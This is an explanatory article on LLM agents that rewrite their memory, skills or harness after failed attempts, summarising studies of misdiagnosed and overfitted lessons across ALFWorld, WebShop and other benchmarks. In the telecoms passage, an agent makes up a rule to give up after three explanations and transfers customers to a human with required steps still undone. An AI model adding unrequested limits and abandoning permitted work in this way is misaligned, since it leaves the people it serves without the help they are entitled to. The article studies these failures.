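# Overfitting and misdiagnosis in LLM agents that learn from their own failures

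## How agents learn from failed attempts

An LLM agent is a large language model, together with the software around it, that acts in an environment over many steps. The environment may be a web browser, a code repository, an online shop or a simulated kitchen. The model, called the backbone, receives an instruction and the latest observation, then picks an action. The action leads to a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The record of one attempt, from instruction to outcome, is called a trajectory.

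By default, an LLM agent starts every task from scratch, so it can make the same mistake repeatedly. Since 2023, researchers have built agents, usually called self-evolving agents, that study their failed trajectories and change the material that guides later attempts. But an agent may misidentify the cause of a failure (misdiagnosis) or write a lesson that fits only the task it failed (a form of overfitting).

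### The learning loop

The agent attempts a task and observes the outcome. A model then goes through the trajectory and writes down what went wrong and what to do next time, which is the reflection step. The agent revises its saved guidance accordingly, stores the new version, and takes on the next task with it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, put the loop into symbols. Without the special restrictions of their experiments, it comes to two lines:

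$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, S_{t-1})$$

$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th task in a stream of tasks, and $\pi_\theta$ is the backbone, whose weights $\theta$ stay fixed. $S_{t-1}$ is the external state, which is everything the agent has saved from earlier tasks, usually as text that the software places in the backbone's context. The task, backbone and state produce the trajectory $\tau_t$. The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw, so a second run at the same task can go differently. The updater $U$ takes the old state and the trajectory and returns the new state $S_t$. Reflection, revision and storage all happen inside $U$, which is typically a language model with its own prompt, and often the same model that just failed.

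Because $\theta$ never changes, everything the agent learns must be stored in $S$. One can easily inspect what it has learned by reading the file. However, a wrong sentence in $S$ reappears in every later task that loads it until an update removes it.

The system also needs a verifier $V$, a program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded and returns $y_t = V(x_t, \tau_t)$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Some systems pass the updater a score, some pass a detailed report, and some pass nothing, so a model has to guess how the attempt went. Even with a detailed report, the updater has to work out why the attempt failed. In a sample that Zhao and colleagues print for a failed household task, the verifier lists four conditions and marks only two as unmet: nothing that should be switched on is on, and the agent is not holding what it should.

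### Two test environments

Much of the research on learning from failure uses ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). It pairs a visual simulation with an equivalent text game, and most work with language models uses the text game. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives a typical opening. The agent is in the middle of a room with an armchair, a coffee table and other furniture, and its task is to "put a pillow in armchair". It can go to objects and take, put down, open, close, heat, cool or clean them. The text describes only what is at the agent's current location, so much of the work is searching. The agent has to visit one place after another until it finds a pillow, then take it to the armchair and put it there.

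ALFWorld has six task types: placing an object, placing two objects, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 "seen" test tasks and 134 "unseen" ones. Seen tasks take place in rooms from the training set with the objects moved around, while unseen tasks use new rooms with different furniture and layouts. The six task types stay the same, so an agent that does well on the unseen set has generalized to unfamiliar rooms, a fairly modest kind of generalization.

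The other environment is *EmbodiedBench* (2025), where the agent works from images. It contains 1,128 test tasks in four environments, ranging from household chores at the level of whole actions to navigation and fine control of a manipulator. Its subsets test separate abilities such as spatial awareness, visual perception and long-term planning. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both environments in *EmbodiSkill*. They point out that the outcome of an embodied task depends on perception, object states and the reliability of execution as well as the quality of the agent's instructions, which makes a failure harder to diagnose.

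### From retrying a task to carrying lessons forward

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) popularized learning through written reflection. Its agent attempts a task, gets a signal of success or failure, writes a short comment on the failed attempt, and tries the same task again with the comment in its context. It keeps only the last few comments, three in the ALFWorld runs. The agent was built on ReAct, a prompting method in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions. Over repeated trials, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while ReAct without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials.

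In one published example, the agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent opens several drawers, reaches desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp, and takes the mug. It then looks for a lamp, tries to use one at desk 2, and fails. In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the retry, it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. Knowing the lamp's location helped, but the advice about order had no visible effect, since the agent still took the mug first.

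When an agent retries a task in the same room, a location is a good lesson to record. Reflexion was designed to solve the task at hand, so the most useful note is the one that fits that task as closely as possible.

Two other systems from the same year carried what they learned over to *different* tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) first lets an agent retry a set of training tasks, as Reflexion does. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes at different tasks, and updates a list of general insights by adding, editing, upvoting or downvoting them. Each new insight starts with a count of two and is removed if its count falls to zero. The model is also prompted to leave individual trials out of the insights so that they apply generally. At test time the agent gets one attempt at each unseen task, with the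 insights and a few similar past successes in its context.

On ALFWorld this agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 40% for ReAct and 54% for Reflexion after three retries. It succeeded 50% of the time with insights alone and 55% with past successes alone, so the past successes helped at least as much as the insights. Raw reflections were poor material for general rules. When the researchers added them to the process that writes insights, accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, fell from 39% to 29%, barely above plain ReAct at 28%. The researchers suspect that some reflections were hallucinated and misled the process.

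*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) carries over code from earlier tasks. Its agent plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, such as one that crafts a stone shovel. It runs a program, reads the error messages and the game's feedback, and rewrites the program until a second instance of the model confirms that the task is done. The agent uses failures to debug a program, but it stores only the confirmed version in a library, from which it later retrieves the five most relevant entries. In a new world, the agent completed four new tasks in all three runs of each. Without the library, it still completed most of them but took longer. For example, crafting a diamond pickaxe took about 36 rounds of prompting instead of 19, and succeeded in two runs out of three.

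Once lessons travel, overfitting becomes possible. Suppose the agent with the mug keeps its note, and the next task puts it in another bedroom where the lamp stands on a side table. "Go to desk 1" now costs it steps. The trouble is that one failed attempt supports many lessons. "The lamp is on desk 1", "look for lamps on desks", "find the lamp before the mug" and "remember what you saw on a surface before you leave it" all fit the trajectory above. A successful retry in the same room cannot tell them apart, and only other tasks can. In the notation of Ju and colleagues, the aim is to raise

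$$J(S) = \mathbb{E}[r(\tau)],$$

the expected success $r$ of an agent with the saved state $S$, averaged over instructions and environments. The updater, however, sees only the handful of trajectories it has been given.

Researchers therefore distinguish source tasks, whose trajectories produced the lessons, from held-out tasks, which play no part in learning and serve only to measure performance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measure performance on both in ALFWorld. After each update, they freeze the agent's state and give it one more attempt at the source task it had failed. At intervals, they also run the frozen agent once on each of the 134 unseen tasks, with all learning switched off. Reflexion's 130 out of 134 is a score on source tasks, because the agent retried the tasks that had produced its notes.

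Held-out tasks can also vary in how similar they are to the task the agent learned from. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent avoids a previously encountered mistake in three situations: the same episode, another episode of the same subtask, and a different subtask. A memorized address can help in the same episode but is probably useless in a different subtask.

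### What current agents revise

An agent can revise its memory notes, its skills, its harness or its weights. A skill is a saved, editable text or program that tells the agent how to do a kind of task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, error messages and retries. Changing the weights requires further training. ALFWorld's original agent, BUTLER, was trained this way to imitate expert demonstrations. Most recent self-evolving agents leave the weights unchanged. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) give the practical reasons in *SkillOpt*: the makers of closed models often do not allow further training, and training open models is expensive.

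*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores an agent's lessons as notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body containing the reasoning or advice. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without an answer key. The system draws strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and simply adds these new notes to the store. For the next task, it retrieves the notes whose source tasks are most similar. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, this raised the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, from 40.5% to 48.8%. The basic design doesn't check notes before storing them, so if the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the system can store the failed method as a recommended strategy.

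SkillOpt revises a single skill document. A separate optimizer model studies batches of successful and failed trajectories and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt ranks the proposals and applies only a limited number at each step because, according to Yang and colleagues, free rewriting can erase useful rules or overfit to a local failure. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), which compares five such methods, reports that the program applies an edit to existing text only if the edit matches exactly one passage. SkillOpt keeps the revised document only if it scores better on a set of validation tasks. The finished skill raised GPT-5.5's score on ALFWorld from 83.6% to 95.5%. The documents are roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and result from only one to four accepted edits.

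Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Harness*, use "harness" more narrowly than usual. Their method changes a structured set of guidance entries that the software injects into the model's context, and leaves the tools and retry logic unchanged. The agent reflects only when an attempt fails or draws negative feedback. Each reflection records a lesson, the trigger for using it, the evidence behind it and a hint about its scope. After a batch of tasks, a second model compares these records with the existing entries and decides whether to add, merge, revise or skip. Entries hold either patterns that recur across tasks or procedures for one type of task. With Claude Opus 4.6, success on TerminalBench 2, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 62.9% to 73.0%.

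All three methods learn by revising text that is given to a frozen model. They differ mainly in who writes the text, how much of it the model sees for a given task, and what checks a lesson must pass before it is added.

The number of trajectories behind a lesson also matters. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, holds that reliable skills need patterns that recur across several trajectories, because any single one mixes useful steps with irrelevant or failed ones. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea furthest. The agent first attempts a whole set of tasks with its skill unchanged. Copies of the same model then act as analysts, each examining one trajectory and proposing a patch to the skill. An analyst assigned to a failure can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and test a fix. The method discards failures that remain unexplained.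 A final stage merges the patches in layers, with instructions to prefer edits that several analysts proposed independently and to drop one-off edits.

Ni and colleagues compared merging with editing the skill after every trajectory, using the same failed attempts at spreadsheet tasks. They kept 200 of their 400 problems for testing. An agent built on the larger of two Qwen models solved 65.8% of the test problems with the merged skill and 61.8% with the sequentially edited one. Merging took about three minutes, while sequential editing took an hour. For the smaller model, the gap shrank to one point, and sequential editing did better on two other spreadsheet measures. Merging seems to help, but not for every agent that uses the resulting skill.

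These methods could use successful trajectories, correct answers, validation scores, or at least a judge's assessment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness without most of these signals. Their agents started with an empty state, learned only from failures, and never saw the verifier's result. They still repaired some of their source tasks but rarely improved on held-out ones.

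## Repairing a failed task without improving on new ones

Zhao and colleagues published this experiment in October 2026 and call the setting cold-start failure-only evolution. The agent starts with nothing saved, and the updater $U$ runs only after a failure ($y_t = 0$), so a success leaves the saved state unchanged. Only the program that runs the experiment has access to the verdict $y_t$, and it also withholds scores, correct answers and expert solutions from the agent and the updater. The agent is not told that every trajectory it studies failed, although it still receives error messages and the results of its own actions.

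The setting is deliberately harsh. Most agents succeed at some tasks and get some feedback on how they did. But an agent new to an environment may have neither successes nor feedback, and that is when learning would help it most.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers built a separate stream of failed tasks for each backbone. A plain ReAct agent attempted each candidate task up to three times, and the task entered the stream only if all three attempts failed. The researchers aimed for 200 tasks in ALFWorld and fewer in each of three other environments. In τ²-Bench-Verified, the agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The study used four working websites from WebArena-Verified: a shop, its administration pages, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab. WebShop is a simulated online store that gives partial credit for buying something close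 to what the customer wanted. People had already checked that the tasks in these environments are solvable, so a failure is usually due to the agent rather than the task.

The experiments tested ten backbones: four Qwen3.5 models, three Gemma 4 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each backbone ran with one or more of ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, and wrote its own lessons.

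The study measures source-task recovery and held-out success. Recovery is the share of retries that succeed after a failed task, excluding retries that follow updates that changed nothing. Held-out success is the share of a fixed set of other tasks that the agent solves with learning switched off. On WebShop, both measures are average scores out of 100.

### What happened to the scores

Agents in all four environments recovered some of their failed tasks. On the WebArena sites, recovery ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%. Held-out scores mostly stayed flat or fell, with a few exceptions. These are some of the results that Zhao and colleagues give for the web environments:

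| Environment | Backbone and method | Held-out score at start | Held-out score at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Reddit | Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | 25.93 | 7.41 |
| WebArena, Reddit | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | 55.56 | 48.15 |
| WebArena, Shopping Admin | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 47.83 | 47.83 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.06 | 23.79 |
| WebShop | GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | 27.40 | 27.70 |
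| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 21.64 | 32.18 |

The large drop in the first row could easily be luck. Reddit has only 27 held-out tasks, the agent attempts each of them once, and Qwen3.5-4B went from seven solved tasks to two. Suppose it lost five tasks and gained none. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all five would be losses one time in 32, and eight backbones on four sites make 32 comparisons. Most of the other WebArena runs also finished at or below their starting score, which is good evidence that the lessons rarely helped but weaker evidence that they did harm.

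The last row shows the clearest gain, but SkillOpt had some help from the verifier. Zhao and colleagues left its validation gate in place, which kept or rejected edits based on their validation scores, although the model that wrote the edits never saw those scores. This may explain part of the gain on WebShop, and also why SkillOpt's held-out scores varied less than those of the other two methods. The gate did not guarantee improvement, however. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt recovered more source tasks than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its held-out score still declined.

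Recovery rates also need some caution, because a retry can succeed by chance. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has about a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row, which is what it takes to fail the three preliminary attempts and then the attempt in the stream. On the next try, it has a 10% chance of success even without a lesson. Chance could therefore account for a good deal of the recovery rates, which range from 3.5% to 15.4%. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent fails by chance on tasks it can usually solve. It took tasks that the agent had solved in most of three runs without memory and reran them, still without memory. The agent failed 9.7% of the time, averaged over eight sets of test tasks. The main recovery figures in the failure-only study have no comparable rerun without lessons, so they probably overstate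 how much the lessons repaired.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether 200 tasks were too few for general lessons to form by extending the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks for Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.1, again using only tasks that the backbone had failed three times. The longer run didn't produce sustained gains, even though the agents only had to apply lessons from familiar rooms to new ones. Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness declined further, and Qwen3.5-4B with SkillOpt levelled off, while both kept recovering some source tasks.

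The design makes transfer harder because the source tasks are all ones that the backbone had failed repeatedly, while the held-out tasks are an ordinary mix that includes many it can already solve. Advice drawn from a very hard task may have little bearing on an easy one, and if the agent would have solved a task anyway, the advice can only lower its score.

### Correct lessons that still did not transfer

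The lessons might have failed to help because they were wrong, or because they were correct but too narrow. Annotators found many wrong ones. To test whether errors were the whole problem, Zhao and colleagues had the lessons checked by hand, then compared agents with all their lessons, only the verified lessons, or no lessons on the same source and held-out tasks.

Qwen3.5-27B used ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench-Verified, and GPT-5.6 Sol used Evo-Harness on those two benchmarks and WebShop. Keeping only verified lessons raised recovery modestly in all five configurations, but in four of them the final held-out score was no higher than that of the agent with no lessons.

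In most cases, the lessons left after removing misdiagnoses helped on the old tasks but not on new ones, so misdiagnosis was not the only obstacle. Lessons can be true and still overfit, as with the Reflexion agent's note about the lamp on desk 1. The researchers read the verified lessons and found that many were similarly tied to particular steps and conditions of the source task.

The experiment does not rule out that the agent learned correct, general lessons but failed to apply them when they were needed, which could also leave the held-out score flat. The test was also small, with two backbones and no SkillOpt runs. Still, the result makes it seem unlikely that better diagnosis alone would have closed the gap.

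### Adding successes, feedback or more interaction

Zhao and colleagues next relaxed the rules one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B throughout:

- In the success condition, the stream contained tasks that the backbone had solved in all three preliminary attempts, and the agent learned only from successful runs.
- In the mixed condition, the stream was a random sample of tasks and the agent learned from successes and failures alike.
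- In the feedback condition, the agent learned from failures as before but could read the verifier's full report.
- In the resume condition, the agent could go back into the environment for ten more turns while reflecting, to test its ideas about what had gone wrong.

Learning from successes gave the largest held-out improvements. It produced the best final score on all four WebArena sites, and on WebShop with SkillOpt. The mixed condition also helped, but usually less. Neither condition included Evo-Harness, which reflects only on failures by design. Feedback and extra interaction generally improved slightly on the original failure-only runs. Doubling the extra turns from 10 to 20 added little, and with ReasoningBank on Reddit, five turns led to the same final score as ten.

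The weak effect of feedback is surprising, given how much some of the reports reveal. In a sample from τ²-Bench-Verified, the verifier lists the calls that the agent should have made, including the order number, the replacement item and the customer's new street address. This is close to a full solution for that customer, but a model reading it still has to work out what the agent should do for the next customer, whose order is different.

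Task difficulty seriously confounds this comparison, because the success condition used tasks that the backbone always solved and the failure conditions used tasks that it never solved. Some of the advantage may come from learning on easier tasks that are more like those in the held-out set. The mixed condition doesn't settle this, since its random sample was also easier than the failure stream.

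### Why a success is easier to learn from

Apart from the confound, there is good reason to expect successes to help. A successful trajectory contains a complete series of actions that worked, so an agent can imitate all of it without knowing which steps were essential. A failed trajectory rules out one series of actions among a very large number. The mistake might be anywhere in it, and the right action may not appear at all, in which case the model has to guess the correction. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) describes this as a credit attribution problem, in which something has to separate the good parts of a failed run from the bad parts before an agent can use it.

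Their own method avoids the problem by discarding failures. The agent starts with a few human-made examples, attempts training tasks, and stores the full trajectory whenever it succeeds. On a new task, it retrieves the most relevant stored pieces at each decision and uses them as examples. No model writes lessons, so the agent can't learn from a wrong diagnosis. With GPT-4o mini as the main model, success on ALFWorld test tasks rose from 73% to 89%. It rose from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on a set of database queries. On ALFWorld, the method improved success more than switching to the larger GPT-4o did.

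Successes can mislead as well. Sarukkai and colleagues found stored trajectories that had reached the goal in spite of bad decisions, and agents that retrieved them tended to copy the bad decisions and fail. So they gave each trajectory $\tau$ a score based on what happened when agents used it:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_{i \in R(\tau)} f_i(\tau)}$$

$R(\tau)$ is the set of tasks during which an agent retrieved the trajectory $\tau$, $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if not, and $f_i(\tau)$ is how often it retrieved the trajectory during that task. A high score means that the trajectory tends to appear in successful attempts. Keeping the best-scoring example for each training task and copying whole collections that were doing well brought performance on ALFWorld to 93%.

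These results show that an agent can improve a lot by learning from successes alone. Sarukkai and colleagues did not try learning from failures, so the results don't show that successes are better to learn from.

### When failures do teach something general

Other researchers have compared learning from failures with learning from successes more directly. They collected trajectories from one set of tasks and varied which ones the agent learned from, and their results were more favorable to learning from failures.

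In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 mini in Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. The agent collected lessons in eight copies of the phone and was tested in two others, which had the same apps but different contacts, files and calendar entries. The model that wrote the lessons knew whether each attempt had succeeded. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a test with GPT-5.5 on requests that require finding and calling several tools. In that test, the model could not see the correct answers, and it could draw lessons from both successes and failures within a single attempt, since a failed run often contains steps that worked. Ouyang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on WebArena's shopping site when they introduced ReasoningBank. The table gives the success rate or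 answer accuracy for each test, in percent.

| Test | No lessons | From failures | From successes | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allard and colleagues, phone apps | 48.3 | 58.9 | 49.9 | 56.1 |
| *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, tool use | 68.1 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, shopping site | 39.0 | not reported | 46.5 | 49.7 |

All three kinds of memory in the middle row beat having no memory, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison in two text games, one about Minecraft crafting and one about science experiments. Lessons from failed runs did better than lessons from successful runs in both games, and combining the two did best.

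Lessons from failures and lessons from successes seem to help in different ways. In the tool-use test, lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, so that it found 81.0% of the tools it needed instead of 75.2%. With lessons from successes, it finished in 5.4 turns on average instead of 6.1, and fewer of its calls were wrong. On the simulated phone, failure lessons raised the score on search tasks from 53.6% to 67.9%, while success lessons lowered it to 47.6%. The test had only 28 search tasks, run three times each, so these figures are rough. On tasks that required a series of actions, both kinds of lesson helped by similar amounts.

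One of the phone lessons transferred to a different task. When rescheduling an event, the agent created the new event but left the old one in the calendar, so it wrote a rule to delete the original after creating the replacement. In a later task, it had to replace several wine tastings with new events, and it recognized the similarity and followed the rule each time. The rule is about how calendars work, which stays the same from one phone to the next, and it doesn't mention any particular event.

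Knowing the outcomes of their attempts partly explains why these agents could learn from failures when those in the failure-only study mostly could not. When Allard and colleagues withheld the outcomes, their agent judged its own attempts correctly only 70% of the time, and its test score fell from 56.1% to 51.2%. But that was still above the 48.3% it scored with no lessons, and revealing the outcomes in the failure-only study produced only limited gains. The choice of tasks may matter more. These agents learned from ordinary failures, many of them presumably near misses. The agents in the failure-only study learned from tasks they had failed every time, where even a correct observation about one mistake may leave them far from a solution. None of these experiments varied difficulty on its own, so this explanation is still a guess.

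An agent can also improve on the tasks it learns from while doing worse on new ones under milder conditions. In a variant of the phone experiment, the agent used its lessons while it was still gathering new ones. It did better on the source tasks, with success on search rising from 53.8% to 59.9%, but its overall test score dropped from 56.1% to 50.7%. Allard and colleagues suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer and more unusual mistakes, so its later lessons don't cover the basic errors that are likely on new tasks.

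For all three methods in the failure-only study, the designers had reported gains on new tasks in tests with richer signals. Evo-Harness is the most informative case because its original version also learns only from failures. Wei and colleagues tested it on ordinary streams of tasks, with feedback such as test results and Claude Opus 4.6 as the backbone. Besides the gain on command-line tasks, success rose from 63.7% to 67.0% on a set of software bugs and from 72.7% to 77.0% on customer service tasks. Weaker backbones improved less. On a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, Opus 4.6 gained 4.5 points and two open-weight models gained about one. Yang and colleagues had given SkillOpt successes to learn from and a separate optimizer model. The failure-only study removed both, so the backbone that had just failed wrote the edits.

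Richer signals don't guarantee improvement either. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested skills from several methods across nine benchmarks and four models, with about 720,000 trajectories. One of the methods, SkillOpt, learned from scored attempts. In 96 comparisons with an agent that had no skill, SkillOpt's skills raised the score by at least five points in 14, lowered it by at least five in 21, and changed it by less than five in the other 61. This was a harder test than SkillOpt's original evaluation, because Qwen3.5-9B built all of the skills and three of the four models that used them were different models. Jin and colleagues also found that skills built from an agent's own experience rarely beat a short skill written by a person.

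## How a failed attempt becomes a false lesson

Many of the lessons in the failure-only study were wrong. Zhao and colleagues had annotators compare lessons with the trajectories behind them, and the annotators found four kinds of error. A model can treat a step that contributed to the failure as a good one, or it can misidentify the cause. It can turn a correct observation into a rule that omits the conditions under which it holds. It can also turn a wrong judgment into an instruction that makes later attempts fail.

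### Crediting a step that contributed to the failure

In one ALFWorld task, an agent using ReasoningBank had 30 steps to "look at statue under the desklamp". It used them like this:

- In steps 1 to 20, it searched ten drawers in numerical order and found neither object.
- In step 21, it went to the first shelf and found the statue.
- In steps 22 to 29, it left the statue where it was and visited the other eight shelves, looking for a lamp.
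- In step 30, it went to the bed, and the attempt ended.

The agent then stored a memory called "Systematic Exhaustion of Container Sets", in which it advised searching every container of one type in numerical order before trying another type, and credited this method with finding the statue. But the drawer search had used up two thirds of the steps and found nothing, and the statue was on the first shelf the agent visited. The updater did not know that the attempt had failed, because the experiment hid the verdict, but the trajectory ended with no lamp in sight and the statue back on its shelf, which should have been a strong hint of failure.

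A correct lesson has to start from what the task requires. In ALFWorld, the agent must be holding the object while the lamp is on. A better lesson would therefore be to check open surfaces before opening drawers, and to pick up the object as soon as it is found. Searching the ten drawers took 20 steps, while searching the nine shelves took nine. If the agent had started with the shelves, it would have found the statue in the first step and still had 21 steps left after the last shelf. Carrying the statue would also have saved a trip back. The agent might still have failed, because it never found out where the lamp was.

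Successful attempts can produce false lessons too. Lee and colleagues describe a rule that ExpeL wrote from several successful runs at the same type of task. According to the rule, the task is complete once the lamp is on and the object is either beside it or in the agent's hand. But in one of those runs, the lamp was on with a pencil beside it from turn 4, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil at turn 8. An agent with this rule later switched on a lamp beside a vase, declared the task done and failed, although it had solved the same task without memory.

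### A wrong cause, a lost condition and a harmful instruction

In the example of a wrong cause, an agent on a shopping site had to open the category page "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves". It found "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" under Home & Kitchen, decided this was the closest match and reported success. The correct page was under Office Products. The agent's lesson was to confirm the current category by looking at the filters and the trail of links at the top of the page. But it had already made that kind of check and read the category name correctly. Its mistake was to accept a similar name instead of looking for the exact one in other departments. The stored lesson doesn't correct that mistake and may make a later agent more confident in the wrong page.

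In the WebShop example, the model identified the cause correctly but left a condition out of the rule it stored. The agent was shopping for a security camera under $50. It searched, then tried to search again from the results page and got an "Invalid action!" message. Clicking "Back to Search" solved the problem. The reflection correctly noted that an agent must go back before starting a new search, but the stored rule requires an agent on a results page to *always* click "Back to Search". An agent that obeyed this rule could never open or buy a product. The agent's instructions already included the correct rule, so even a correct lesson would have added very little.

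Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measured the harm that overly broad lessons can do. They ran an agent with and without each new lesson $u$ and calculated the average change in its score on a group of tasks $C$:

$$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left[J(\Theta \oplus u, x) - J(\Theta, x)\right]$$

The verifier scored the agent with and without each lesson in its memory on three groups of tasks: tasks where the lesson should help, tasks that looked similar but where it should not apply, and tasks the agent had already solved. Many lessons raised scores in the first group and lowered them in the second. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones on both the look-alike tasks and the previously solved ones. Many of the harmful lessons were repaired by later narrowing the conditions under which they applied, which suggests that the core of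 the advice was often sound.

The clearest case of a harmful instruction comes from the telecoms tasks in τ²-Bench-Verified. After one failure, the agent stored a rule that if a customer cannot find a phone setting after three differently worded explanations, it should stop any troubleshooting that depends on that setting and transfer the customer to a human. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single episode cannot establish that three is the right limit, and that two possible repairs were not tried in that episode.

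The agent cited this rule in at least two later attempts, and both failed. In one, the customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent had decided to explain how to switch on data roaming, then remembered the rule and transferred the customer with six required actions still undone. In the other, the agent caused the confusion by telling the customer to look for menu items that were actually the internal names of diagnostic tools. When the customer could not find them, the agent applied the rule and transferred the customer. The agent's written reasoning shows that the rule prompted both transfers, but Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these attempts without the memory, so the agent might have failed anyway.

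*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that keep notes on what they learn about their world. One agent wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Some agents performed worse after 30 hours than at the start, and the researchers suspect that false beliefs in the agents' notes were the cause. The errors differed from agent to agent, and some agents recorded none.

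A false lesson is only one way memory can lead to failure. Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model then compared the failed and successful runs and attributed 20% of the failures to a wrong lesson and 12% to a sound lesson applied outside its scope. It found no link to memory in 48%. These figures depend on the model's interpretation of the agent's stated reasoning, which may not reflect the failure's actual cause.

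### How common the errors were

Zhao and colleagues hired three annotators, all university students or graduates, to estimate how often each error occurred. For each update, the annotators looked at the task, the failed trajectory, the model's reflection and the resulting change to the memory, skill or harness. They recorded every error that the evidence supported, so one update could count in several columns. The table gives the percentage of reviewed updates with each error.

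| Environment | Backbone and method | Credited a harmful step | Named a wrong cause | Lost a condition | Gave a harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 41.3 | 46.5 | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.8 | 39.7 | 28.8 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 29.9 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 21.2 | 31.0 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
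| τ²-Bench-Verified | Qwen3.5-27B, ReasoningBank | 34.0 | 53.2 | 29.8 | 42.6 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 37.8 | 48.6 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 27.9 | 44.2 | 34.9 | 32.6 |
| τ²-Bench-Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 31.7 | 39.0 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | 43.3 | 31.3 | 23.9 | 38.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B, Evo-Harness | 28.2 | 32.4 | 23.9 | 36.6 |
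| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | 19.7 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 23.0 |

On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank named a wrong cause in 46.5% of its updates, compared with 31.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness. The stronger model may not account for the whole gap, because the two agents also used different methods. With Evo-Harness, Qwen3.5-27B named a wrong cause in 38.6% of its updates, so about half of the 15.5-point gap remains when both models use the same method.

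Even that half is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of updates reviewed, but the percentages fit counts of 49 out of 127 for Qwen3.5-27B with Evo-Harness and 35 out of 113 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With samples that small, the 7.6-point difference could well be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made fewer errors than Qwen3.5-27B with the same method, but it credited harmful steps slightly more often on τ²-Bench-Verified and lost conditions slightly more often on WebShop.

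The table doesn't show how many lessons were free of error. In the first row, the four rates add up to 155.9%, or an average of about 1.6 errors per update. The share of updates with at least one error could therefore be anywhere from 46.5% to 100%. It would be 46.5% if the other errors all fell on updates that also named a wrong cause. Some overlap is natural, since a wrong cause often leads to a harmful instruction.

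The study also doesn't report agreement between the annotators or whether more than one of them checked each update. The categories require judgment. One annotator might classify the "Back to Search" rule as a lost condition, another as a harmful instruction, and a third as both. The rates are good evidence that faulty lessons were common, but small differences between the rates mean little.

### Bad luck and imaginary failures

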